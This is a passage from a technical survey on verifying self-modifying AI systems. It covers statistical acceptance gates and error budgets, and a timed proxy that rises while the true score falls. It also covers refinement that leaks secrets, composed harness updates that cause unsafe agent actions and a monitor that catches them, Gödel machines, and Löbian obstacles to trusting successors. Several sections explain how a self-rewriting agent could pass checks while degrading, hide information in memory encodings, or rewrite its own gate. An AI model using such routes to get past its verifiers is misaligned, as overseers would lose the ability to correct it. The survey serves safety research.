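The system also can't be free to rewrite everything. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, access to the confirmation data, the test code and the budget record in a "protected verification layer" that the successor can't change. Even a restart that set the attempt counter back to 1 would break the guarantee, because the system could then use the same budget twice. A certificate issued under the old rules doesn't authorise a change to the evaluator, which needs its own justification. The guarantee therefore covers a system that can modify its working parts but not the layer that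 verifies them, much like the agent Exo with its external guardian.

### How much the budget helps

To measure the effect of the budget, Wu and colleagues used a program whose true score they could calculate exactly. The program estimates the area under a curve by Simpson's rule, which divides the curve into intervals, and a rewrite can change only the number of intervals. The score is the share of 36 test problems on which the error is within a tolerance. For each combination of method and tolerance, they made 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes each. With a tolerance of 0.001, the results were as follows.

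| Method | Runs with a bad acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight tasks only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at level 0.05 every time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test under the shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

A short screening test was not enough. Every run with a bad acceptance included at least one change that lowered the score. However, the average final score was only about 2 points lower than with the budget, presumably because later changes undid much of the damage. The budget produced no bad acceptances in 2,000 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.19%, but it required about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

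The middle row fits the theory poorly. Testing each candidate at an ordinary 5% level, with no budget across attempts, did just as well and required less testing. With the stricter tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone produced no bad acceptances, so the extra tests didn't help.

In a second set of experiments, on artificial data, the two approaches did differ. The candidates included improvements, harmful changes and changes with no effect. Between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs had a bad acceptance when the gate tested each candidate at 5%, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the budget. Even the higher rate is far below the 87% chance of at least one error in 40 independent decisions with a 5% error rate, because many candidates were real improvements and screening stopped many of the others before the main test.

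Nearly all the mistakes that the budget prevented were also harmless. They involved accepting changes with no effect, which counts as an error because the theorem is about improvement. In each setting, at most one of the 2,000 runs with ordinary tests accepted a harmful change. The budget made the gate miss more improvements, and the final score was lower in all four settings. When the larger improvements were worth 0.10, the gate accepted an average of about 0.3 improvements per run with the budget and 1.3 without it.

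Wu and colleagues claim no practical advantage for the budget over ordinary tests. The budget adds a guarantee for cases nobody has simulated, including a long series of harmful candidates. Whether the guarantee is worth the missed improvements depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether someone could reverse it.

They also tried the method on a real image classifier trained on 100 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The first rewrite gained 11.9 points on 25,000 confirmation draws, and the gate accepted it. The second had gained 0.43 points on development data, but on new draws it corrected 401 of its predecessor's errors and made 405 new ones, and the gate rejected it. This single run of two attempts shows that the procedure works on a trained model, but it is too small to estimate the procedure's error rate.

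### The price of later tests

Stricter tests need more data. Let $\mu$ be the successor's true gain, and let $1-\beta$ be the chance that the gate accepts it, which statisticians call the power of the test. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that a simple test has at least this power if the number of paired observations $n$ satisfies

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac1{\alpha_k}}+\sqrt{\ln\frac1\beta}\right)^2 .$$

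For a gain of one percentage point and 80% power, we set $\mu=0.01$ and $\beta=0.2$. The formula then gives about 180,000 paired observations at the ordinary level of 0.05, and about 327,000 at the tenth attempt's level of $0.05/110$. The number keeps growing, but more slowly, and reaches about 577,000 at the thousandth attempt.

The size of the gain matters far more. Detecting a gain of a tenth of a point takes 100 times as many observations as detecting a gain of one point, or 18 million at the 0.05 level. If the gate tolerates a loss of $\varepsilon$ and the successor is exactly as good as its predecessor, $\varepsilon$ replaces $\mu$ in the formula. With the margin of 0.2 points from the first example, the test would need about 4.5 million observations to accept an equal successor four times out of five. A wide margin is tempting because it requires fewer observations, but a narrow one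 keeps $n\varepsilon$ small.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because the formula allows for the worst possible variation in scores, while two neighbouring versions usually succeed and fail on the same tasks. In the second ImageNet attempt, the two versions differed in correctness on about 3% of draws. By a standard normal approximation, detecting a one-point gain at that rate would take about 2,000 pairs at level 0.05, and about 5,500 at the tenth attempt's level. Testing small edits therefore takes far fewer pairs than the general formula implies, but the number still grows with the inverse square of the gain.

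If the amount of testing can't grow, the gate has to miss more improvements. In the artificial experiments, the main test used at most 512 observations, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and an improvement of 0.10 meant that their average was 0.10. The test had a 28.7% chance of accepting that improvement at level 0.05, but only a 4.6% chance at the stricter level used for the tenth attempt. A better test could raise the chance at that stricter level, but to no more than 14.6% with 512 observations.

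Alpha-death returns in the long run. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of acceptances over an infinite run is finite if each attempt can produce only evidence of limited strength and the test keeps to its error level in a suitable comparison case with no improvement. The system therefore eventually stops changing, however good its proposals are. The theorem doesn't usefully indicate when, because for 512 observations its upper limit on the expected number of acceptances is $2^{512}$ times the budget, far more than any system could make.

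### Guaranteed gains and a ceiling

A system that limits each mistake can still improve very slowly if it learns only that each accepted rewrite was "better". The theory by Cai and colleagues, from September 2026, attaches a number to each acceptance. Their test uses the division into failed and retained tasks described earlier. From a validation set, the gate estimates $\hat L$, the amount that changes on failed tasks add to the overall score, and $\hat D$, the average absolute change on retained tasks. It accepts a successor only if

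$$\hat L\ge\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad\hat D\le\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is now the margin on retained tasks, not an error budget. The thresholds must also leave a positive gain after allowing for errors in the estimates:

$$\Delta=\tau-e_L-(1-\hat Z+e_Z)(\delta+e_D)>0 .$$

Here $\hat Z$ is the estimated failure rate of the current agent, and $e_L$, $e_Z$ and $e_D$ are bounds on the estimation errors. Suppose the agent fails 20% of tasks, the margin on retained tasks is 5 points, and each error bound is 1 point. Then $\tau$ must be more than 5.86 points. With $\tau$ at 8 points, every accepted rewrite raises the expected score by at least 2.14 points, provided the error bounds hold.

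Over a sequence of $n$ steps, let $\beta_t$ be the probability that the error bounds fail at step $t$. If these probabilities add up to at most $\beta$, then with probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$J(p_n)-J(p_0)\ \ge\ \sum_{t\ \text{accepted}}\Delta_t .$$

The argument is again a union bound over the steps, which holds even if later steps depend on earlier ones. Each acceptance raises the guaranteed score by $\Delta_t$, whereas with a plain margin it could lower that score by $\varepsilon$.

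Since the score can't exceed 100%, a guaranteed minimum gain also limits the number of rewrites. An agent that starts at 80% and gains at least 2.14 percentage points per rewrite can rewrite itself at most nine times.

The test may stop even sooner. No successor can add more than $1-J(p)$ to the score, but the test requires it to add more than $(1-Z)\delta$ on failed tasks, plus an allowance for error. Once the current agent is good enough, no successor can meet that requirement. Cai and colleagues show that their test can approve something only if

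$$J(p)<1-(1-Z)\delta-e ,$$

where $e$ combines the estimation errors.

The controller reaches this ceiling quickly. Take $\delta=1/8$, which allows it to lose one of its eight good cases, and ignore estimation error. At first $Z=0.2$, so a rewrite has to add more than $0.8\times\tfrac18=0.1$. Repairing case 9 alone adds exactly 0.1, so the gate rejects it. If the people in charge install this repair anyway, the controller scores 0.9, and the next rewrite has to add more than $0.9\times\tfrac18=0.1125$. Only 0.1 is left to gain, so the gate would reject even a successor that answered all ten cases correctly.

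It does so because the rule subtracts the largest loss the margin allows from every candidate's gain, even when the candidate loses nothing. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule that instead subtracts the loss measured for that candidate, with an allowance for error. Under this rule, the perfect controller has a measured loss of zero and a gain of 0.1, so it passes if the estimates are accurate enough. The original ceiling results from how the gate accounts for losses, and further improvement may be possible above it.

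The remaining difficulty is that smaller gains take more runs to measure. The researchers prove that any test with a low enough error rate needs, in the worst case, a number of candidate runs that grows at least in proportion to $1/u$, where $u=1-J(p)$ is the distance to a perfect score. In the design they give for their own rule, the number of tasks and the number of repeated runs each grow roughly as $1/u^2$. An agent that fails one task in a thousand is therefore much harder to improve safely than one that fails one in ten.

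Lack of evidence can stop a system from improving long before it is nearly perfect. Cai and colleagues had a language-model agent generate 288 edits to its harness for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. The target was a gain of at least 5 points on failed tasks and an average change of no more than 50 points on retained ones. Only two edits passed validation, which used 48 tasks in each setting. Cai and colleagues later ran the edits repeatedly on separate tasks, and between 26% and 39% met the target, depending on how the agent had generated them, though these figures were very uncertain. One rejected edit had an estimated gain of 14.6 points on failed tasks, but its lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5. Further runs supported an overall improvement of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks.

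## Losses the comparison does not catch

The losses in the last section came from a margin that the gate allowed or from noise in its measurements. Even if the gate allows no margin and its measurements have no statistical error, a system can pass every comparison and still get worse.

### A timed score that rises while the true score falls

As explained earlier, a gate can be exact if it limits how long each program may run. Proposition 2 in the paper by Moser and colleagues shows what can happen when such a gate approves a series of rewrites. Suppose a program is given ten tasks, each with the correct answer 1. Its true score is the number of tasks on which it eventually outputs 1. Its timed score counts only those on which it does so within $T$ steps, as a benchmark with a time limit would.

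Version $p_i$ works like this:

- On tasks 1 to $i$, it outputs 1 at once.
- On tasks $i+1$ to $10-i$, it idles for $T+1$ steps and then outputs 1.
- On the last $i$ tasks, it outputs 0.

| Version | Right in time | Right but late | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | none | 1 to 10 | none | 0 | 10 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 2 to 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| $p_2$ | 1 and 2 | 3 to 8 | 9 and 10 | 2 | 8 |
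| $p_3$ | 1 to 3 | 4 to 7 | 8 to 10 | 3 | 7 |
| $p_4$ | 1 to 4 | 5 and 6 | 7 to 10 | 4 | 6 |
| $p_5$ | 1 to 5 | none | 6 to 10 | 5 | 5 |

Each rewrite speeds up one late answer and replaces another with a wrong one. The timed score counts late and wrong answers as zero, so it rises by one and the gate accepts the rewrite. With $2k$ tasks, $k$ rewrites raise the timed score from 0 to $k$ but lower the true score from $2k$ to $k$.

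A stricter relation would not have helped, because the fault is in the proxy and affects every relation computed from it. If the gate counts a late answer as no answer, each successor repeats every answer its predecessor gave in time and adds two more, one right and one wrong. Under this time limit, then, each successor meets even the stricter standard of refining its predecessor.

These programs never run the gate, unlike the contrary program in the proof that no gate is perfect, so the time limit that defeats that program does not prevent drift. The drift also occurs without any change in the evaluator, since the timed score is the same throughout.

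They suggest keeping the short limit for each rewrite but re-evaluating with a larger one from time to time. In this example, a limit a little over $2T$ steps is enough to count the late answers. But comparing $p_3$ only with $p_2$ under the larger limit would show a loss of one task, when the system has lost three since the start. To find the whole loss, someone must have kept $p_0$ or its score under the larger limit. If the slow answers took longer than the larger limit too, the loss would stay hidden. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the editor adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

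Proposition 2 shows that this drift is possible but not that it is common, and a program that idles on purpose is artificial. However, an editor might produce the same pattern by teaching an agent to give up early on hard tasks. Whether that is a loss depends on what people want from the agent. If nobody can use an answer that arrives after $T$ steps, the timed score is the right one and the system has improved.

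### Versions that cannot be ranked

Most systems have to be good at more than one thing. Suppose each version gets two scores, perhaps for helpfulness and caution, and the gate rejects a successor only if it is worse. Here "worse" means lower on at least one score and no higher on the other. The gate would accept both of these rewrites:

$$(5,5)\ \to\ (8,3)\ \to\ (4,4)$$

The third version is worse than the first on both helpfulness and caution, even though each version counts as no worse than its immediate predecessor. The second passes the comparison because it gains three points on helpfulness, and the third passes because it gains a point on caution.

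With a margin, the total loss after $n$ rewrites was at most $n\varepsilon$, but here there is no such limit. The sequence $(5,5)\to(6,0)\to(1,1)$ also passes, even though it loses four-fifths of each score in two steps.

The same thing can happen with relative correctness if the gate rejects only successors that are strictly less correct. The controller $p_0$ is right on cases 1 to 8. The gate accepts a successor that is right only on case 9, because $p_0$ fails that case. It then accepts a further successor that is right only on case 8, because the previous one fails that case. After two rewrites, the controller has lost seven of its eight original right answers.

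The gate went wrong by asking for a successor that is *not worse than* its predecessor. It should have asked for one that is *at least as good as* its predecessor, which for two scores means

$$q_1\ge p_1\quad\text{and}\quad q_2\ge p_2 .$$

"At least as good as" and "not worse than" are the same requirement when there is a single score, but with two scores only the first is transitive. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) distinguishes them in general terms. "At least as good as" is a positive relation, which describes a way in which two things are related, while "not worse than" is a negative one, which only describes a way in which they are not related. So two things that nobody can compare are each "not worse than" the other.

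This problem may remain even if a full judgment of overall quality replaces the two crude numbers, because such a judgment may not rank every pair of versions. Joseph Raz gave a reason to think so in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable.

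His example has the same problem as the numbers. Someone can switch from the improved legal career to music, which is not worse, and then to the original legal career, which is not worse than music. They end up with a slightly worse legal career than the one they started with.

Some philosophers think that in such cases one career must be better, or the two exactly equal, and that we merely can't tell which. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness in "better than". Chang argues that the options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. A sufficiently bad sculptor is clearly less creative than Mozart, so those two are comparable. A series of small improvements connects that sculptor to Michelangelo, and Chang finds it implausible that any one of them could make a sculptor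 incomparable with Mozart.

It makes little difference to a gate which explanation is right. If the musical career is on a par with both legal careers, then parity is not transitive either, since one legal career is better than the other. If the explanation is ignorance or vagueness, a gate that accepts any option not shown to be worse will still allow both switches. The gate is safe only if it requires the successor to be shown to be at least as good.

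That demand rules out every trade-off. From $(5,5)$, the gate would have to reject $(8,3)$ and even $(100,4.9)$. The more criteria there are, the fewer edits pass. If an edit were equally likely to raise or lower each of ten independent scores, only about one edit in a thousand would lower none of them. Relative correctness treats every question as its own criterion, and it would have rejected all five updates between comparable models that Sheng and Lu examined, although each raised average accuracy.

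A simpler remedy is to add the scores together with fixed weights. With equal weights, the three versions score 10, 11 and 8, so the gate rejects the last one. Any positive weights would stop this sequence. Since $(4,4)$ is lower than $(5,5)$ on both scores, its weighted total is lower too, so at least one of the two steps must reduce the total. The weights don't have to be correct for this purpose, so the remedy works here even if Raz is right that no correct weights exist. But bad weights let the gate accept bad trades, such as $(11,0)$ in place of $(5,5)$ when the weights are equal.

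Feng and colleagues proposed, for medical software, comparing each successor with every version accepted so far. This also excludes $(4,4)$, but it would still let the system move from $(5,5)$ to $(6,0)$ and stay there.

### Properties that no single run has

Refinement was the strictest relation short of equivalence, and it might seem to protect everything worth protecting. It does not protect secrets. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give an example that amounts to a two-line program:

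$$\begin{aligned}&h:=\text{a secret bit}\\&\text{output } 0,\ 1\text{ or } h\end{aligned}$$

The second line allows an output of either 0 or 1, and the output may differ from run to run. Both outputs are possible whether $h$ is 0 or 1, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on the secret. Suppose a successor replaces the second line with "output $h$". The successor is a refinement because it does only what the predecessor allowed, but it reveals the secret on every run.

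The predecessor also leaks some information about $h$. If it makes the three choices equally often, its output matches $h$ two times out of three. It still satisfies the policy, which concerns only which outputs are possible.

The predecessor could have produced each of the successor's runs, so the leak exists only in the pattern across runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition that each run meets or fails by itself a trace property, where a trace is the sequence of states in one run. An example is "never write to the network after reading a file". Secrecy is a hyperproperty, which is a condition on the whole set of possible runs.

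Refinement removes runs from this set, so it preserves any hyperproperty that every smaller set of runs would also satisfy. Clarkson and Schneider identify these "subset-closed" hyperproperties as the ones with which refinement works. A limit on the average response time over all runs is not subset-closed. Suppose a system has two possible runs, with response times of 0.2 and 1.4 seconds. The average is 0.8 seconds, which meets a limit of one second. A refinement that keeps only the slow run raises the average to 1.4 seconds and breaks the limit.

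Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, give a simple way to recognise safe cases. Refinement preserves a hyperproperty that refers to runs only with "for all", but may break one that also includes "there exists". The secrecy of the two-line program is of the latter kind, because it requires that for every run there exists a run with the other value of $h$ and the same output. The successor eliminates the runs that had to exist. For conditions like this, Lamport and Schneider can promise in general only that an *equivalent* program also satisfies them.

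The problem also occurs in realistic code. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a program with several threads, one secret variable and two public ones. The threads share a stack, a data structure that returns the most recently added item first. If each stack operation takes effect in one indivisible step, someone who controls the order in which the threads run cannot force a public variable to equal the secret. Replacing this stack with a published concurrent stack that refines it lets them do so, even though the replacement preserves any safety property of the program's own state.

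Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that the name may be an overstatement, since refinement is meant to preserve what a specification describes, not the properties of the specification itself. The paper also points out another way to leak information, which arises when a program may store one abstract value in several concrete forms. A malicious developer can hide information in the choice of form and use it later to alter results. A rewrite could do the same with an agent's memory files, and a comparison that treats the forms as equal would not detect it.

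A gate can include secrecy in the relation it checks. In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025), a new system counts as a security-preserving refinement only if it satisfies each of two conditions whenever the old system does. Roughly, the first condition is that actions an observer shouldn't know about don't change what that observer can see. The second is that states that look alike to the observer still look alike after the same action. Together they imply that secrets don't affect what the observer sees. But the guarantee is relative, so if the old system fails one of the conditions, the new one may fail it too.

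Another remedy is to include the hyperproperty in the initial specification. The Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* uses "pop-refinement", in which a specification is a condition on whole programs and each step narrows the set of programs that satisfy it. Every hyperproperty that the initial specification implies therefore holds for the final program. This is an absolute specification, so it protects only the secrets that someone thought to specify.

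For secrecy, at least, that specification can be short. It requires two copies of the successor, run with the same public inputs and different secrets, to give the same public outputs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that running several copies together can check any hyperproperty whose violations always show up in a fixed number of runs. Checking secrecy this way requires knowing which inputs are secret, but not which answers are right. However, the check is stricter than the policy in the example. The original two-line program would also fail it, because two runs of that program can give different outputs.

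### Updates that are safe only separately

Agents often change one part at a time, and a gate may test each change separately against the current version, then install several together. Let $p+u$ be program $p$ with update $u$. Even if the tests are exact, $R(p,p+u)$ and $R(p,p+v)$ do not imply $R(p,p+u+v)$.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bank assistant. One update adds Bob to the group of people the prompt allows to use the stored bank accounts. Another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to an account nobody meant him to use.

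To find out whether such failures arise without an attacker, the researchers used published methods to generate updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. The language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, stayed fixed. For each request and each pair of updates to different components, they ran four configurations: neither update, each one alone, and both. A pair was eligible only if the agent behaved safely in the first three configurations and could still do the task with each update alone. An eligible pair counted as a failure if the agent violated the benchmark's safety rule with both updates and the record of its actions showed that the combination was responsible.

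They found 43 failures on three benchmarks. The last four columns of the table show how many still occurred under different protections.

| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | No protection | Re-testing the whole harness | Re-testing selected changes | Checking every action | Their monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
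| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 1,411 | 43 | 12 | 14 | 1 | 3 |

Testing all pairs would not have been enough either. On two of the benchmarks, the researchers also tried three updates at once. In 18 of 716 eligible triples, the agent was safe with no updates, with any one and with any two, but unsafe with all three.

These results are evidence that agents can fail this way, but they do not measure how often deployed agents do, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues say that they did not set out to measure that. The AgentDojo requests were 60 variants of a single refund calculation, and the updates came from a pool of only eleven, so the 22 failures are far from independent. On Agent Security Bench, the new tool always gave the agent a consequential power, such as shutting down a system or changing grades. The failure rates of 14% and 1.5% on these two benchmarks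 therefore mostly reflect how the researchers built the tests.

Testing the installed combination instead of the separate parts helped, but it missed 12 of the 43 failures. Such a test reveals an interaction only if one of its tasks uses all the relevant parts together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten versions each of three kinds of component, there are 1,300 combinations of two or three components, and one more version of any component adds another 120.

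While the agent is running, the researchers' monitor keeps a graph of which component versions might affect each other. When an update arrives, it proposes new interactions near the changed part of the graph, and a smaller language model discards the implausible ones. If all the parts of a recorded interaction become active before the same action, a safety checker examines the action and can block it.

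This left three of the 43 failures, compared with one when the checker examined every action. The monitor called the checker for 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds to each task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. The agent completed about as many tasks as with the full check, or slightly more.

The monitor applies an absolute standard to each action rather than comparing versions. In these experiments, the checker used the same safety criterion that the benchmark used to count failures. The results therefore show that the graph is good at choosing which actions to check. Someone would still have to supply the criterion for an agent whose unsafe actions nobody has defined.

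## Successors that choose their own successors

In every example so far, the gate stayed the same while the programs changed. Exo's guardian and the protected verification layer of Wu and colleagues stay outside the part that the system can edit. But a program that can rewrite all of itself can also rewrite its gate, and then each version judges its replacement by its own rule:

$$p_{t+1}=\begin{cases} q & \text{if } G_{p_t}(p_t,q)=1\\ p_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

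The only change from the earlier formula is the subscript on $G$, which shows that the gate belongs to the version now running.

When a successor will choose its own successors, the contract has to cover how it approves later rewrites as well as the answers it gives. Suppose a successor of the ten-case controller gives exactly the same answers as $p_0$ but has a gate that accepts every candidate. It passes even the equivalence test, but the version after it may get all ten cases wrong. A contract that also covers approval refers to itself, because it defines an acceptable version as one that works properly and accepts only acceptable successors.

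### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, dealt with this by comparing whole futures. His machine starts with a program $p$ that contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its makers know about the environment, and a utility function $u$. A typical $u$ is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

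The proof searcher looks for a piece of code, called *switchprog*, together with a proof that running it would be worthwhile. *Switchprog* may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher. The statement to prove is the target theorem, which in simplified notation is

$$u(\text{run } \textit{switchprog} \text{ at time } t_1)\;>\;u(\text{keep running } p \text{ at time } t_1).$$

The theorem specifies a time, $t_1$, because finding and checking a proof takes a while, and a proof about a moment that has passed is useless. When the machine has a proof, it checks that $t_1$ is still in the future, waits until then, and hands control to *switchprog*.

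The right-hand side covers everything $p$ might do later, including finding and switching to a better rewrite. If the machine could expect to do better by waiting, the target theorem would be false. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite "globally optimal", but this means only that switching now beats continuing this particular search. His proof assumes only that the axioms are consistent. Consistent axioms can still prove false statements, so in general the result needs the stronger assumption that everything the axioms prove is true.

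The left-hand side also covers everything that follows the switch, so the comparison accounts for how the successor will choose its own successors. Schmidhuber's later survey *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) points out that a rewrite can be optimal even if it destroys the proof searcher. That could happen if the machine had little time left and could put it to better use than searching for proofs.

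Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed form of the target theorem, with $\ge$ in place of $>$. The machine then changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse. Like the relational proofs about two loops, this relative guarantee can save a lot of calculation, because the proof has to show which side is higher but not what either side is worth. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the time it takes to install the change.

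But the machine can compare the two sides only because someone wrote $u$ into its axioms at the start. It can replace $u$ later only if the replacement scores highly enough under the existing $u$. If the makers of the controller wrote a $u$ that rewards $p_0$'s mistaken answer to case 9, the machine could prove that repairing the mistake would make things worse as measured by $u$. The Gödel machine therefore compares programs with each other by an absolute standard, which its makers have to get right in advance.

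Schmidhuber writes that any proof of a target theorem "automatically proves" that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. That follows from what the two sides include, but finding the proof is still the hard part. For example, the faster proof searcher is useful only if the rewrites it finds sooner are real improvements. It will accept those rewrites because the axioms prove that they are improvements, so to show that the speed-up is worthwhile, the machine seems to need a proof that its own axioms can be trusted.

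### Löb's theorem and the obstacle it creates

A predecessor can't check in advance everything its successor will do, especially if the successor is more intelligent. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares describe the task as making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even when those versions are far more intelligent. The natural argument for trusting a successor is that it acts only on what it has proved, and that what it has proved is true. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* why an agent usually can't establish the second claim.

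Let $S$ be the formal system in which the agent reasons, and let $\mathrm{Prov}_S(A)$ mean that $S$ proves the sentence $A$. The agent needs to know that

$$\mathrm{Prov}_S(A)\rightarrow A .$$

By Löb's theorem, a system $S$ can prove the statement "if $S$ proves $A$, then $A$" only for sentences $A$ that it can already prove.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

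1. Suppose $S$ proves $\mathrm{Prov}_S(A)\rightarrow A$.
2. Let $S'$ be $S$ with "not $A$" as an extra axiom. Then $S'$ proves that $S$ does not prove $A$.
3. If $S$ does not prove $A$, then adding "not $A$" causes no contradiction, so $S'$ is consistent. $S'$ can follow this argument too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, $S'$ must be inconsistent. Adding "not $A$" to $S$ therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that $S$ proves $A$.

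Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, illustrates the problem with a machine that may perform some action only when it has verified $A$. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system $S$, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine can now infer that $S$ proves $A$, but not that $A$ is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already predict that the check will succeed. A successor is a harder case than an assistant, because the predecessor must approve it before it has proved anything, so there is no proof to fetch.

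One remedy is to change the machine's instructions so that either $A$ or "$S$ proves $A$" permits the action. This works for the assistant, but Weaver gives two cases where it fails. The machine might prove "$A$, or $S$ proves $A$" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that $S$ proves each of $A(0)$, $A(1)$, $A(2)$ and so on, without being able to prove that $A(n)$ holds for every $n$. An agent that approves a successor needs something like this general statement, because it has to rely on all the successor's later conclusions at once.

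### What the partial solutions give up

The simplest way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker system. Start with ordinary arithmetic as $T_0$, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_5$ can approve a successor that uses $T_4$, and so on down to $T_0$, where the approvals stop. Each successor can prove less than its predecessor, even though self-modification is meant to improve the agent.

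Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an endless sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the next one sound, meaning that whatever the next one proves is true. But Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are not sound, because each proves something false about the whole numbers.

Fallenstein constructs a sequence that avoids this fault but proves less:

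$$T_n = \mathrm{PA} + \big(\psi(n)\rightarrow \mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})\big).$$

Here PA is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, and $\mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})$ states that the next theory is consistent. The condition $\psi(n)$ states that $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. For any particular $n$, PA can check $\psi(n)$ by calculation, so $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent. But PA can't prove that $\psi(n)$ holds for every $n$, which is why the sequence doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem. If ZFC is consistent, all the theories are sound. From some point onwards, they also have the same strength by a standard measure.

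Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is enough to trust its proofs about goals of the form "this must never happen". Suppose the successor wrongly proves that some plan will never destroy the world. Then the world is destroyed by some definite time, and if the world is computable, PA can prove this by calculation. The successor's theory contains PA, so it would prove both the statement and its opposite. If the theory is consistent, any "never" statement it proves about such a world must therefore be true. The argument doesn't work for goals of the form "this must happen eventually", because no finite calculation can show that something never happens.

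Weaver uses the same system for predecessor and successor but changes what the agent needs to know before it acts. He replaces truth with assertibility, where a sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. His axioms allow inferring "$A$ is assertible" from $A$, but not the reverse. The resulting system proves that all its theorems, and its own consistency, are assertible. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, since being assertible is not the same as being true.

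Allowing the step back, from a sentence being assertible to its being true, would lead to a contradiction. Let $L$ be a sentence which states that $L$ is not assertible. If $L$ holds, then $L$ is assertible by the permitted step, which contradicts $L$. The system therefore proves that $L$ is false. If it could also take the step back, it would conclude that $L$ is not assertible, and so would prove both $L$ and its negation. Weaver also has to give up the law of excluded middle, the rule that every sentence is either true or false, for sentences that mention assertibility.

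An agent built on this system has to act when it knows that $A$ is assertible, even though it can't conclude $A$. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, which is reassuring for the people who build the agent. But the agent itself can't prove in general that assertible arithmetical sentences are true, because Löb's theorem would then apply.

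### The procrastination paradox

Trouble with goals that must happen "eventually" is not limited to Fallenstein's theories. Suppose an endless line of agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, acts one after another. Each can press a button or leave it to a later agent, and all that matters is that someone presses it eventually. Agent $k$ reasons in theory $T_k$ and follows this rule:

$$\text{agent } k \text{ presses}\iff T_k \text{ does not prove that a later agent will press.}$$

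Now suppose that each theory proves the next one sound, which is the kind of trust that tiling was supposed to provide. Agent $k$ can reason as follows:

1. If agent $k+1$ presses the button, then an agent after $k$ presses it.
2. If agent $k+1$ doesn't press it, then by the rule $T_{k+1}$ proves that an agent after $k+1$ will. Since $T_{k+1}$ is sound, one of them does.
3. Either way, an agent after $k$ presses the button.

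So agent $k$ has proved that it can leave the button alone. Every other agent proves the same thing, and nobody ever presses it.

Every agent's conclusion is false, so none of the theories is sound. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a general theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an endless series contains PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them can be true only of "nonstandard" models, which are number systems that include infinitely large numbers as well as 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a system, an agent might press the button at a step that ordinary counting never reaches.

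This is an unusually clear failure of a relative guarantee. Each agent is exactly as committed to the button as the one before, so comparing an agent with its predecessor reveals nothing wrong. The controller could fail in the same way on case 10, which $p_0$ doesn't answer. Each version might come with a promise that it or some later version will answer case 10, and each successor would be no worse than its predecessor because it comes with the same promise.

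According to a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Reflective Oracles and the Procrastination Paradox*, the paradox is an induction with no base case. The paradox disappears if the relation between agents and their successors is well-founded, meaning that no chain of successors goes on forever. Loops have the same problem, since Hoare's rule doesn't show that a loop ends. To prove that it does, one finds a whole number that decreases on every pass and can't go below zero.

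A contract for delegation can include such a number. Let $V(p)$ be the number of times that version $p$ and its successors may still pass the task on. The contract then requires

$$V(q)<V(p),\qquad V(q)\in\{0,1,2,\dots\},$$

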